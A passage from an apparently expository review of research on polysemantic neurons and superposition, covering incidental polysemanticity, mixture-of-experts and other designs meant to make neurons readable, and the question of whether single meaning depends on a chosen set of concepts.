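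Suppose a feature has weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on three neurons, and $\lambda = 0.03$. The squared length is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.3. The two larger weights grow and the smallest shrinks. As the direction's length approaches 1, the threshold rises until it exceeds the second weight, which then shrinks too. In the end only the first weight is left, so the feature is now entirely on the neuron where it started out strongest.

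Two features start out strongest on the same neuron with probability $1/m$. There are $d(d-1)/2$ pairs of features, so one should expect about $d^2/2m$ such collisions. In half of them the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and training drives at least one of them off the neuron. In the other half the signs are opposite, nothing separates the features, and the neuron stays shared. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore about

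$$\frac{d^2}{4m}$$

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a network with 256 neurons and four in a network with 4,096. The researchers trained networks with 256 features at widths between these two, and the number of polysemantic neurons followed the formula fairly closely. The experiments matter because the derivation is incomplete, since nobody has proved how the three terms of the loss interact throughout training.

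The formula also implies that adding neurons reduces sharing slowly. A network with 256 features would need more than 16,000 neurons for the expected number of shared neurons to fall below one. A proof about training sparse autoencoders in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) assumes a similarly large number of neurons, at least the square of the number of features, so that each feature very probably starts with a neuron that focuses on it alone.

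However, most of the benefit comes at much smaller widths. Each shared neuron represents two features, so the fraction of features that share a neuron is about $d/2m$. This is half when neurons and features are equal in number, but only 5% when there are ten neurons per feature. A mostly readable network with a few mixed neurons therefore needs far fewer neurons than the square of the number of features.

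### Does it depend on features that never occur together?

No input to this network contains two features. A reader of the report objected that the result probably depends on this. If two features share a neuron with opposite signs and both are present, they cancel, so training favors separating them. The reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features occurred independently and often enough. The researchers replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, so the mechanism should still dominate, but they agreed that someone should test the prediction.

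A small calculation suggests that both sides may be right, for different features. Suppose features A and B share a neuron with opposite signs, and another neuron is unused. A is present in a fraction $p$ of inputs, and both are present in a fraction $q$. Sharing the neuron adds $2q$ to the expected squared error. If A gains a small weight $\epsilon$ on the unused neuron while its direction stays at length 1, the error falls by $2q\epsilon^2$, but the penalty rises by about $\lambda p \epsilon$. When $\epsilon$ is small enough, the penalty rises by more than the error falls, so training in small steps leaves the features sharing a neuron, even though fully separating them would lower the loss.

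How hard a collision is to escape depends on how often its features occur together. With $\lambda = 0.01$, if B is present on 1% of the inputs that contain A, the new weight has to reach about 0.4 before the move lowers the loss. If B is present on 10% of them, the weight only has to reach 0.05, and random fluctuations in ordinary training could plausibly carry it that far. So collisions should be more likely to last when their features rarely occur together.

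Other details of the network may matter just as much. Two features can share one of its neurons harmlessly because the neuron's activation can be negative, which a ReLU neuron's can't. The report suggests that sharing could also be harmless when two features never occur in the same context, because later layers could use the context to tell them apart. The L1 penalty on activations is also uncommon in practice, but Lecomte and colleagues later found that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect. The earlier report suggests that nonlinear activation functions and layer normalisation (which rescales a layer's activations) might too. It is unknown which of these, if any, operates in language models.

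One later test used features that do occur together, but it is weak evidence. In *Motivation*, a post on a personal site, Stanley Ngugi tested networks with twelve neurons per hidden layer and eight features in three groups, where features in the same group were often present together. Ngugi reports 18% less interference with an L2 penalty on the weights than with an L1 penalty, but that comparison also changed the activation function. When only the penalty differs, the gap is about 8%, which is smaller than the variation between random seeds in the baseline. The measure also concerns directions found by a sparse autoencoder, so it doesn't count shared neurons.

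### Steering a network to a different minimum

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) had earlier provided better evidence on features that occur together. Its data had 512 features, each present on one input in 64, so an average input contained eight. A fixed random matrix compressed the feature values into 64 numbers. The network received these numbers, passed them through a layer of ReLU neurons (usually 1,024) and was trained to output the original 512 values.

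Jermyn and colleagues had invented the features, so they could check which ones each neuron responded to. They presented every feature alone at full strength and divided each neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and they called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

They then trained the same network with different learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment during training. The loss was the same every time, but the neurons differed. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. At low learning rates, a large share of the layer's neurons responded to most of the features. Training had reached different minima of the loss, some much easier to interpret than others.

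The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. This makes sense for a network that receives compressed features, because a negative bias suppresses interference.

Jermyn and colleagues used this to steer training. They lowered all the starting biases by 1, so that no neuron fired at first. A ReLU neuron that never fires gets no gradient, so they also applied weight decay to the biases, which moved them slowly back towards zero until neurons began to fire. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so the final network would be a minimum of the original loss. Networks trained this way were mostly monosemantic at every learning rate, and their loss was as low as before or slightly lower.

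An L1 penalty on activations made the neurons about as monosemantic, with a slightly higher loss. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, the same kind of penalty preserves shared neurons. The penalty can have both effects because it discourages the diffuse arrangement in which every neuron responds a little to everything, but may still leave some pairs of features stuck on one neuron.

In another task, the network had to recover the absolute values of features that could be positive or negative. Here the more monosemantic networks had lower loss. This is the most direct support for calling sharing an accident, because training had settled on polysemantic networks even though they performed worse. Steering training toward monosemantic networks was also harder in this task. The researchers had to combine negative starting biases with either a high learning rate or slower bias decay.

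### The neurons that stayed mixed

Even the steered networks kept some polysemantic neurons. A network that received 64 numbers had 65 of them, one that received 32 had 33, and one that received 128 had about 130.

Jermyn and colleagues worked out what the polysemantic neurons do. A faint reading is probably interference, but it might be a weak feature, so the best guess for the feature's value is slightly above zero. A monosemantic neuron with a negative bias outputs exactly zero for a faint reading. The polysemantic neurons together add a small amount to each output, in proportion to the apparent strength of its feature. This is a linear function of 64 inputs, so more than about 64 neurons would add little. The researchers could not explain why the number of polysemantic neurons is always slightly higher than 64.

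These leftover neurons do useful work that concerns all the features at once, so they are not accidents. It is unclear that giving them separate meanings would improve the network, and a person who labelled each one with its strongest features would misunderstand it.

### What extra neurons bought

Jermyn and colleagues also varied the number of neurons. The loss fell as they added neurons until there was about one per feature, then barely changed. Adding more mostly increased the number of monosemantic neurons. A second neuron for the same feature let the network estimate that feature's strength more accurately.

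The effect of steering depended on the network's width. With 16 to 128 neurons, the steered and unsteered networks had the same loss. With 256 to 512, the steered ones did slightly worse, and above 512 they did better. This fits the researchers' tentative middle position that sharing compensates for having too few neurons for the task, and that separate meanings are the more natural solution when a network has enough.

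The extra neurons increased the computation needed to run the networks. Jermyn and colleagues made what they called a naive attempt to reduce it by removing connections at random before training, but the loss rose so much that ordinary networks performed better for the same amount of computation.

Their results also bear on the objection about features that occur together. Polysemantic networks appeared even though each input contained about eight features and there were twice as many neurons as features. When the researchers made features more common, the steered networks eventually became more polysemantic, contrary to the objector's prediction. Almost no monosemantic neurons remained when the average input contained twice as many features as the network had input numbers. The test is imperfect because the input was already compressed, and exact recovery was impossible with that many features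 present.

### Are separated solutions too rare to find?

Butterworth (2025) argues in *Superposition Without Compression* that solutions that keep meanings separate make up a tiny fraction of all low-loss solutions, so a network will usually end up entangled even when it has enough neurons to avoid it. He therefore warns against inferring from polysemantic neurons that a network is short of capacity.

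Suppose, for example, that a layer has two neurons and two features, and that every rotation of the features gives the same loss. Only four angles in the full circle line both features up with the neurons. Even if we count angles within one degree of these as aligned, about 98% of the circle gives mixed solutions. A rotation in ten dimensions has 45 independent angles, and almost all of them have to be right at once, so the share of separated solutions is tiny.

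Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, replied that Butterworth was treating superposition and polysemanticity as the same thing, and Butterworth accepted the correction. A rotation mixes features across neurons without putting any of them in superposition, so the argument supports polysemantic neurons as a default but gives much less reason to expect overlapping feature directions in a network that has room to avoid them.

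The count of solutions is also a guide to what training finds only if training picks among them roughly evenly, and there is good reason to doubt that it does. ReLU and penalties on activations make some rotations better than others. In Jermyn and colleagues' networks, changing the learning rate or starting bias was enough to move training from mostly mixed solutions to mostly separated ones, at the same loss. This is consistent with the weaker claim that training that does nothing to favour separate meanings will often not produce them, but not with Butterworth's stronger claim that superposition is inevitable given the space that training searches.

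### Telling accidents from necessity

The accident view and the counting view differ most clearly when the network gets wider but the number of features stays fixed. Under the counting view, there is no reason for sharing to continue once there is a neuron for every feature. Lecomte and colleagues' formula predicts that sharing will continue but decline in proportion to $1/m$. If Butterworth is right, extra width may not reduce it at all. Toy models can test this because the experimenter sets the number of features. In a language model, a wider layer may also represent more features, so finding mixed neurons in a very wide model would not show which view is correct.

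The accident view also implies that some neurons go unused while others are shared. In the example with 256 features and 256 neurons, the 64 shared neurons represent two features each, so another 64 represent none. If a network shared neurons only because it had too few, we would not expect a quarter of them to be unused.

Repairs should also work differently depending on whether the sharing is accidental or caused by a shortage of neurons. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes copying a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies so that the network's output stays the same, adding a little noise to their incoming weights, and training for a few more steps. The aim is for each copy to take over one of the two features. In a network short of neurons, a feature that previously had no place might move into the new space, and the mixing would return.

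Chance can decide which features share a neuron even when some features have to, so finding different mixtures each time the same network is trained from a new random start does not show that the sharing is an accident. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) describes pairs of toy networks that had to represent 64 features with 8, 16 or 32 neurons and differed only in their starting weights. The two networks in a pair spread the features they both represented over their neurons differently, and almost no neuron had a close counterpart in the other network.

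This makes the evidence from language models hard to interpret. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. Only 1–5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs across models, and those neurons usually had clear interpretations. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that such neurons appear early in training, that more than 80% of them persist from one checkpoint to the next, and that removing them raises the loss significantly. The remaining neurons could be products of chance, as the accident view suggests, or each model could have settled on one of many ways to divide too few neurons among too many features.

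Chance is probably not the whole explanation. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, found that some patterns of interference between unrelated features recur across language models of different families and sizes. Random starting weights alone would not produce this recurrence.

Lecomte and colleagues called for research on how much performance a network would lose if its neurons were less polysemantic, but nobody has yet measured what share of the polysemanticity in a large model is accidental. Shi and colleagues point out that a list of what each neuron responds to can't determine this share, because it shows neither how many features the network represents nor whether their directions overlap. It is also unclear whether researchers could identify accidental polysemanticity from the trained weights alone or would need a record of how the network was trained.

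## The view that sharing is a design choice with a price

Barez and colleagues attribute superposition to "architectural permissiveness" and deny that it is inevitable. In their account, designers could discourage it by limiting how many neurons may be active or how many connections may be nonzero, so that fewer units can jointly support a feature. Designers could also build networks from different parts, so that researchers study learned transformations rather than features stored in activations.

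Whether designers can afford to give each feature its own neuron depends on how much computation and memory a dedicated neuron uses.

### The cost of a neuron that rarely fires

In an ordinary layer, a neuron takes the same amount of computation on every input, whether or not it fires. Giving five features a neuron each therefore takes five times as much computation as putting them all on one neuron. This no longer holds in the limiting case that Elhage and colleagues consider, where a network computes only the neurons that fire.

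Suppose each of the five features is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. A neuron shared by all five fires when at least one is present, which happens on 4.9% of inputs. Five dedicated neurons fire a total of five times per hundred inputs on average. Separating the features then takes about 2% more computation, and the extra computation is used only on inputs with two or more of the features, where sharing causes interference.

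Elhage and colleagues also made preliminary comparisons of how much different arrangements reduce the loss relative to how often their neurons fire. Superposition did not seem to be the best arrangement by this measure, although in the limit it became as good as dedicated dimensions.

Besides the extra storage, there is a practical obstacle to skipping inactive neurons. A network normally has to compute a neuron's weighted sum to determine whether it fires, and that sum is a large part of the computation that skipping the neuron would save. The network therefore needs a method that uses less computation to predict which neurons will fire for a given input.

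### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts makes this prediction for whole blocks of neurons. It replaces a layer with $N$ smaller networks, called experts, and a router that gives each expert a score for the current input. Only the few experts with the highest scores run. If expert $i$ produces $E_i(x)$ and the router gives it weight $g_i$, the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i E_i(x)$$

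where $g_i$ is zero for every expert that did not run. One can also view the whole layer as a single very wide one in which most neurons are switched off for any given input.

Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts networks would have less superposition. Superposition is useful because features occur far more rarely than neurons run, and a mixture of experts reduces that difference by running each neuron less often. They suggested this might also explain why mixtures of experts had improved performance less than one might expect, since ordinary networks already gain some of the same benefit through superposition.

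Mixtures of experts avoid only some of the unneeded computation because they run neurons in blocks. If a neuron for German belongs to an expert that the router also uses for French, the network computes that neuron on French text too. Elhage and colleagues claimed only that mixtures of experts made competitive networks without superposition more plausible, not that they were the right solution.

### Toy mixtures have less superposition but higher loss

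*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested the prediction by turning Elhage and colleagues' toy model into a mixture of experts. An ordinary (dense) network compressed 100 equally important features into 20 dimensions. The mixtures divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts and ran 1, 2 or 5 of them on each input.

The dense network represented the most features per dimension, and this number fell towards one as the number of experts increased. In a smaller example with 20 features and six dimensions, the dense network represented ten features and a mixture of three experts represented eight. Features in different experts could not interfere, but some features within the same expert still did.

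The measure behind the main result is a weighted average over experts, divided by the number that run on each input, but the paper describes the weights in two ways that are not equivalent. Under one description, the score would fall merely because more experts run. The comparison with the four-expert network avoids this problem because that network runs only one expert at a time, and it too had less superposition than the dense network.

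Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that mixtures may be more interpretable "without sacrificing performance", but their measurements don't quite support this. The dense network had lower loss at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The networks stored the same number of parameters (apart from the router), so the mixtures used only a fifth to a quarter as much computation.

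The result is different if the amount of computation per input stays fixed and each added expert brings its own parameters. In tests with two or three features, the average loss fell as Chaudhari and colleagues added experts. The sharp boundaries between dropping a feature, having it share a dimension and giving it its own also became gradual. This fits the argument that sharing is a design choice better, since the claim was only that a network could have dedicated neurons with little extra computation, assuming that storage was plentiful.

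Removing superposition completely this way could take enormous storage. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a network with a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur together. If five of 100 features are present on each input, it needs about 75 million experts. An ordinary layer with 100 neurons could also keep all the features apart. Compared with that layer, the construction does less arithmetic inside the experts but needs vastly more parameters, and its router has to choose among all the experts.

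Experts do not automatically represent features separately, either. In 100 networks with ten experts each, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no feature that was free of substantial overlap with others. The number fell to 335 when the researchers set the router's starting weights so that each expert initially received its own group of features. In this paper, "monosemantic" means only that a feature's direction does not overlap with others. The experts' hidden layers also have no ReLU, so the experiment tests the prediction about superposition but does not show that individual neurons have single meanings.

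### Are the neurons of real mixtures easier to read?

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, studied neurons in 12 language models, some dense and some mixtures of experts. They trained probes on between one and 64 neurons to detect 58 properties, including parts of speech and features of code and LaTeX. They scored each probe by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if the probe finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms.

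Probes limited to a single neuron often scored close to 1 in the mixtures. They scored much lower in dense models, where probes needed more neurons to reach similar scores. To check whether size explained the gap, Herbst and colleagues compared two models from the OLMo family. The mixture, OLMoE-1B-7B, stores about seven billion parameters and uses about one billion per token. Probes scored higher in it than in the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven billion per token. Scores also tended to be higher in models that run a smaller share of their experts. They were noticeably lower in Mixtral-8x7B, which runs a quarter of its experts, than in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%, though these models differ in many other ways.

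However, the method favours mixtures. For each property, Herbst and colleagues kept the best result from any layer of a dense model, but from any expert in any layer of a mixture, so mixtures had many more chances to score well. They also tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it. The full sample had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but an expert that specialises in LaTeX may receive mostly LaTeX. If 95% of its tokens are positive, a probe that labels every token positive has an F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.67 on a balanced sample. Some of the neurons' apparent clarity may therefore come from how the router selects tokens.

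Even a fair test of this kind would show only that some neuron detects a property well. The neuron might also respond to other things that are missing from the sample. Herbst and colleagues think the whole expert may be a better unit to interpret, though they do not claim that experts are free of superposition. A language model could write accurate descriptions of most of the experts they examined, including one that closes brackets in LaTeX.

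*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) also found evidence of specialisation at this level. It examined about a million sparse autoencoder latents per layer and found that, in every layer, more than half were each dominated by a single expert. This suggests experts divide up the features, but a neuron inside an expert could still respond to several of that expert's features.

### Softmax linear units

Before these tests, Elhage, Hume, Olsson and colleagues had tried to discourage sharing by changing only the activation function. Their replacement, described in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), multiplies each neuron's input by a weight that depends on the whole layer. The weights are positive, add up to 1 and strongly favour the largest inputs. If four neurons have inputs 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first neuron's output is about 3.8, so a feature on a single neuron passes through almost unchanged. If all four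 have input 4, each output is only 1, so a feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its strength.

In blind ratings, people found more of the resulting neurons easy to explain. But the researchers also found evidence that the design had hidden other features instead of separating them, which made those features harder to interpret than before. A normalisation step after the activation function may have allowed this, because it can scale faint activations back up. A design can therefore raise the share of readable neurons without reducing the total amount of mixing, so counting readable neurons does not show whether mixing has fallen.

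### A mixture of experts built for readable neurons

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) designed MoE-X, a mixture of experts, to have readable neurons. They first trained small language models on the written moves of chess games. Chess is useful because the board position gives known properties that a neuron could be tracking. For each property, they found the neuron that predicted it best, then averaged those neurons' F1 scores into a measure called coverage.

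Wider layers increased coverage. Having fewer neurons active at once usually did too, although the sparsest models were not always the best. A model with layers 16 times as wide as its residual stream scored 0.53, while one with layers only 4 times as wide scored 0.45, even with a sparse autoencoder that brought its parameter count close to the wider model's.

Very wide layers are expensive to run, so Yang and colleagues turned to mixtures of experts and made two changes to the usual design. They used ReLU inside each expert, because the more common GELU function rarely outputs exactly zero. They also changed the router so that it chooses the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. Counting the active neurons would require running every expert, so the router estimates the number from the mean and spread of each expert's weights. If an expert has $D$ neurons, and their inputs are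 roughly normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then about

$$D\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$$

neurons will be active, where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below its argument. The router's scores tracked the true counts closely, with a correlation stronger than −0.95.

In the main chess test, every model used the same number of parameters per move. The dense models had 4,096 neurons per layer. MoE-X and Switch, an ordinary mixture of experts, each had eight experts of 2,048 neurons and ran two of them per move. The reconstruction score measures how much of the board one can recover from the neurons.

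| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, softmax linear unit | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Switch | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X was more readable than the dense models on both measures and had slightly lower loss. But Switch, a standard mixture of experts, had nearly the same coverage, so almost all of MoE-X's gain in coverage came from using a mixture of experts. MoE-X's special features mainly improved reconstruction. Most of that improvement came from ReLU, which alone raised the score from 0.734 to 0.829. In the dense model, ReLU made both scores worse, which suggests that sparse activations help only when the layer also has enough neurons.

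The mixtures had 16,384 neurons per layer, four times as many as the dense models. Coverage uses the best neuron for each property, so having more neurons would by itself raise it somewhat. MoE-X also started from a dense model's weights, which may have lowered its loss. A coverage of 0.428 is still low, so many properties of the board had no neuron that tracked them well.

Softmax linear units did worse than the ordinary dense model on every measure in this test. The test was one small experiment on chess, but the result is a poor sign for a design meant to make neurons easier to interpret.

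Yang and colleagues then trained models on ordinary text and compared their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. On OpenWebText, the small models had perplexities of 22.83 (dense), 18.36 (Switch) and 19.42 (MoE-X). The medium models had 17.19 (dense), 15.43 (Switch) and 14.78 (MoE-X). On three other datasets, MoE-X sometimes did better than Switch and sometimes worse. Designing a mixture for readability therefore seems to have made its predictions little worse than those of an ordinary mixture.

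The comparison with dense models is less informative because the mixtures used more computation. The small mixtures used 180 million parameters per token, and the small dense model used 124 million. The second active expert accounts for the extra 56 million, so a small mixture with eight experts stores about 520 million parameters, roughly four times as many as the dense model. The mixtures' better perplexity is what one would expect from models with more computation and more stored parameters.

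To test readability, Yang and colleagues had a language model describe 1,000 randomly chosen neurons and then predict from each description which new texts would activate the neuron. The test texts included both weak and strong activations, which makes it harder for a neuron with several meanings to score well on its top examples alone. The small MoE-X did about as well as the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on the small dense model, and the medium MoE-X did better. Running the dense model through its sparse autoencoder raised its perplexity from 22.83 to 31.60, while reading MoE-X's neurons directly does not raise perplexity at all.

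### More neurons without more parameters

Mixtures of experts need extra storage because each new neuron comes with a full set of weights. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, avoided this by giving each neuron fewer connections. They trained a small network almost to convergence, then replaced every neuron with two or four copies and gave each copy a separate share of the original neuron's inputs. Copying the outgoing weights would have added parameters, so they removed the smallest weights until the number of nonzero parameters matched the original. They then trained both the split network and the original for another 25 rounds.

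Their first tasks used invented logical formulas, so they knew what the features should be. Each formula divided its variables into groups of four, called clauses, with no variable in more than one clause. An input satisfied the formula if all four variables in at least one clause were true. With eight clauses and eight neurons, the original network was right 78.7% of the time. Splitting each neuron in two raised this to 99.4% when the split kept each clause's variables together, and to 88.7% when the split was random.

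Kong and colleagues explain why random splits help by counting how often a neuron can read whole clauses. If each copy reads a random fraction $1/\alpha$ of the variables, it can read all $k$ variables of a given clause with probability about $\alpha^{-k}$, and all the variables of two given clauses with probability about $\alpha^{-2k}$. There are $\alpha$ times as many neurons, so the number that can read both clauses in full falls by a factor of $\alpha^{2k-1}$. For $\alpha=2$ and $k=4$, that is a factor of 128, while the number that can read any one clause in full falls by a factor of only 8.

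This works well only if there are enough original neurons. By the formula that Kong and colleagues derive, a network needs about 40 for a 95% chance that every one of eight clauses still has a neuron that can read all of it. With only eight original neurons, about three of the clauses would have no such neuron on average, which may be why the random split did clearly worse than the informed one.

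On images, random splits did about as well as splits based on which inputs the trained weights seemed to group together. Kong and colleagues think their grouping method probably failed to find the true features, so knowing those features might still help. In one test with a network trained on raw images, however, the grouped split reached 42.3% and the random split 14.9%.

They also tested whether the copies need separate inputs. In a control, each copy kept the same number of connections but received a random set of inputs that could overlap with the other copies' inputs. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, with image descriptions from a pretrained model as the inputs.

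| Neurons before splitting | Not split | Split, overlapping inputs | Split, separate inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7 | 51.0 | 50.9 |
| 8 | 57.8 | 64.8 | 65.8 |
| 16 | 69.7 | 71.8 | 72.8 |
| 32 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| 128 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 79.4 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that widening alone does not explain the gains and that separate inputs matter. This holds for networks with 32 or more neurons, where the control did worse than the original network. But in narrower networks, where the gains were large, the control achieved most or all of them. The benefit nearly vanished by 128 neurons. It persisted at larger widths when the number of categories grew with the network, as expected if the benefit depends on the number of features per neuron.

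Splitting raised total feature capacity, which is evidence that it reduced superposition, but some of the rise reflects only the larger number of neurons. For a formula with 128 variables, the total rose from 7.7 to 16.9 with informed splits and to 13.8 with random ones. Total capacity cannot exceed the number of neurons, so the original eight neurons were already at 96% of their limit. The network with informed splits must have had 32 neurons, because 16 could not reach 16.9, and it used about half of its possible capacity.

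The result for 32 variables is more convincing. With eight clauses, eight neurons could in principle give each clause a full dimension. The original network reached a total capacity of only 3.9, and splitting raised it to 7.0. Training had left capacity unused, which also fits the view that some sharing is accidental.

If these results hold for larger networks, sharing neurons can be a disadvantage when the number of parameters is the main limit. But most of the networks had a single hidden layer, and none was a transformer. The split networks also need more memory for activations, and they reduce computation only on hardware that can skip zeros. Kong and colleagues found that a regular pattern of zeros, which some existing chips support, worked almost as well as a random one.

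### When extra width ends interference

A simpler option is to give the network enough dimensions that features don't have to share them, and accept that it will be larger. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) did this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* to find out whether interference makes networks easier to fool. Each input to their small network contained evidence for several classes, and the network had to identify the class with the most evidence. An attack succeeded if a small change to the input changed the network's answer without changing the correct answer.

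The pentagon of five directions in a plane shows how interference makes such attacks possible. Suppose class 1 has evidence 1 and the other classes have none. The network's reading is 1 for class 1 and 0.31 for its neighbour, class 2, so it correctly outputs class 1. If an attacker then raises the evidence for class 3, the other neighbour of class 2, to 0.7, the reading for class 1 falls to 0.43 and the reading for class 2 rises to 0.53, so the network outputs class 2 even though there is no evidence for it.

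When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to one another. None of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any strength they tried. Adding classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed made the network steadily more vulnerable to attack.

Image classifiers separated their classes less completely. With ten classes, widening the layer before the output from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12 and raised accuracy from 58.7% to 89.3%. Some overlap remained, and attacks still succeeded, probably for other reasons as well.

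Extra dimensions also do not help if training leaves them unused. When Stevinson and colleagues increased the weight decay in a classifier with 384 dimensions, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variation in activations fell from 29 to 6. Attacks then followed the pattern of overlaps between class directions much more closely. A designer who wants separate features may therefore have to change the training as well as the width. These experiments measured overlap between directions, not whether individual neurons were mixed.

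### What each design spends

The table compares each design with the network its researchers used as a baseline. "Arithmetic" means computation per input, leaving out the router.

| Design | Neurons or dimensions | Stored parameters | Arithmetic | Loss or accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy mixture of experts (Chaudhari and colleagues) | Same | Same | A fifth to a quarter | Loss higher by about 0.03–0.08 |
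| MoE-X on chess (Yang and colleagues) | 4 times as many | More | About the same | Loss 0.211, against 0.213 |
| Small MoE-X on text (Yang and colleagues) | 8 times as many | About 4 times as many | About 45% more | Perplexity 19.42, against 22.83 |
| Softmax linear units on chess (Yang and colleagues) | Same | Same | About the same | Loss 0.216, against 0.213 |
| Split neurons (Kong and colleagues) | 2 or 4 times as many | Same number of nonzero weights | About the same if hardware skips zeros | Much more accurate if narrow, about equal if wide |
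| One dimension per class, ten image classes (Stevinson and colleagues) | 10, against 2 | Slightly more | Slightly more | Accuracy 89.3%, against 58.7% |

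## The view that meaning is single only relative to a set of concepts

Anyone who pays for dedicated neurons needs a way to check that each one has a single meaning. Usually a person looks at the inputs that activate the neuron and judges whether they belong together. On one view, this judgement depends on the person as well as the network, because the two may have different ontologies, meaning different sets of concepts into which they divide the world. The argument has five steps:

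1. To call a neuron polysemantic is to judge that the things that activate it are unrelated.
2. People use human concepts to make this judgement.
3. A network may divide the world differently.
4. A neuron that tracks one property in the network's ontology can therefore look mixed to us.
5. Adding neurons would not cure this, because the network never used the neuron for two features.

The first step applies even to the exact definition of superposition. The definition mentions only directions and recoverable values, but it applies to a list of features, and somebody has to choose the list. Suppose a neuron's activation is $f_1 + f_2$, where $f_1$ is the strength of cat faces and $f_2$ the strength of car fronts. If the list contains $f_1$ and $f_2$, two features share the neuron, but if it contains only their sum, $g = f_1 + f_2$, the neuron has a single meaning, even though its activations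 are the same.

The example also shows why the argument needs a limit on which concepts count. Any set of triggers falls under some concept, even if only "cat face or car front", so if every such concept counts, no neuron is ever polysemantic. Philosophers face a closely related difficulty, the disjunction problem, in explaining why a mental state that occurs in response to horses, and sometimes to cows on a dark night, means "horse" and not "horse or cow on a dark night". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that statistical comparisons of activations can't answer such questions, and that one may have to look at how a system uses its representations in a task. The ontology view needs a similar restriction, counting a property as single only if the network uses it as a unit.

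### How reliable are judgements of meaning?

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives reason to distrust the judgements in the first two steps. The researchers ran about 625,000 sentences from four text collections through the language model BERT. For each neuron they examined, they took the ten sentences from one collection that activated it most, and two annotators decided whether those sentences had a pattern in common. The annotators also judged the top sentences for random directions and sets of sentences drawn at random, without knowing whether a set was random.

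| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both found a pattern | Only one found a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

At least one annotator found a pattern for every random direction, and in about half of the sets of random sentences.

The patterns also differed between collections of text. Neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs in one collection, to sentences that begin with a date in another, and to people taking things out of pockets and briefcases in a third. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

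So whether a neuron looks mixed depends partly on who looks and what they look at, which supports the second step. But the ontology view predicts that people will miss a unity that is there, and these annotators mostly made the opposite error, seeing unity in directions that nobody had reason to think meaningful. Bolukbasi and colleagues also explain this without appealing to unfamiliar concepts. Each collection occupies its own region of activation space, and neighbouring sentences in BERT tend to be similar, so the top sentences along almost any direction will resemble one another.

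These results don't show that neurons in general are no more meaningful than random directions, because the "neurons" here are the 768 coordinates of BERT's final vector for a sentence, and no ReLU or similar function makes their axes special. The samples are also small. Shi and colleagues point out that the paper has no confidence intervals, and by a rough calculation the true rates for neurons and random directions could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

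### Reasonable ontologies that disagree

Human languages show that two sensible sets of concepts can group things differently. In Lakhota, a language of the northern United States, the word *wi* covers both the sun and the moon. An English speaker who found a neuron that fires for both might call it polysemantic, though a Lakhota speaker already has one word for both. Japanese links the sun with divinity and time, and !Xóõ, a language of southern Africa, links it with thirst.

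These examples come from *On the universal structure of human lexical semantics* (2015), in which Youn, Sutton and colleagues studied 22 basic meanings, such as "star", "water" and "mountain", in 81 languages. They translated each meaning into each language and then translated the resulting words back. If a word also had a second meaning, they linked the two.

The links differed between languages, but they formed clusters, such as one for water and another for stone and mountains. When Youn and colleagues grouped the languages by geography, climate or literary tradition, the groups' clusters were much more alike than chance would produce, and they differed no more than one would expect from random samples of languages. In every group, "sea" and "salt" were closer to each other than to "sun".

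This evidence makes it plausible that a network could merge neighbouring concepts that English separates, but it gives no reason to expect a sensible ontology to merge cats' faces with the fronts of cars. A shared word is also weak evidence for a shared concept. English uses "day" for both the hours of daylight and a period of 24 hours, but English speakers can easily tell the two apart.

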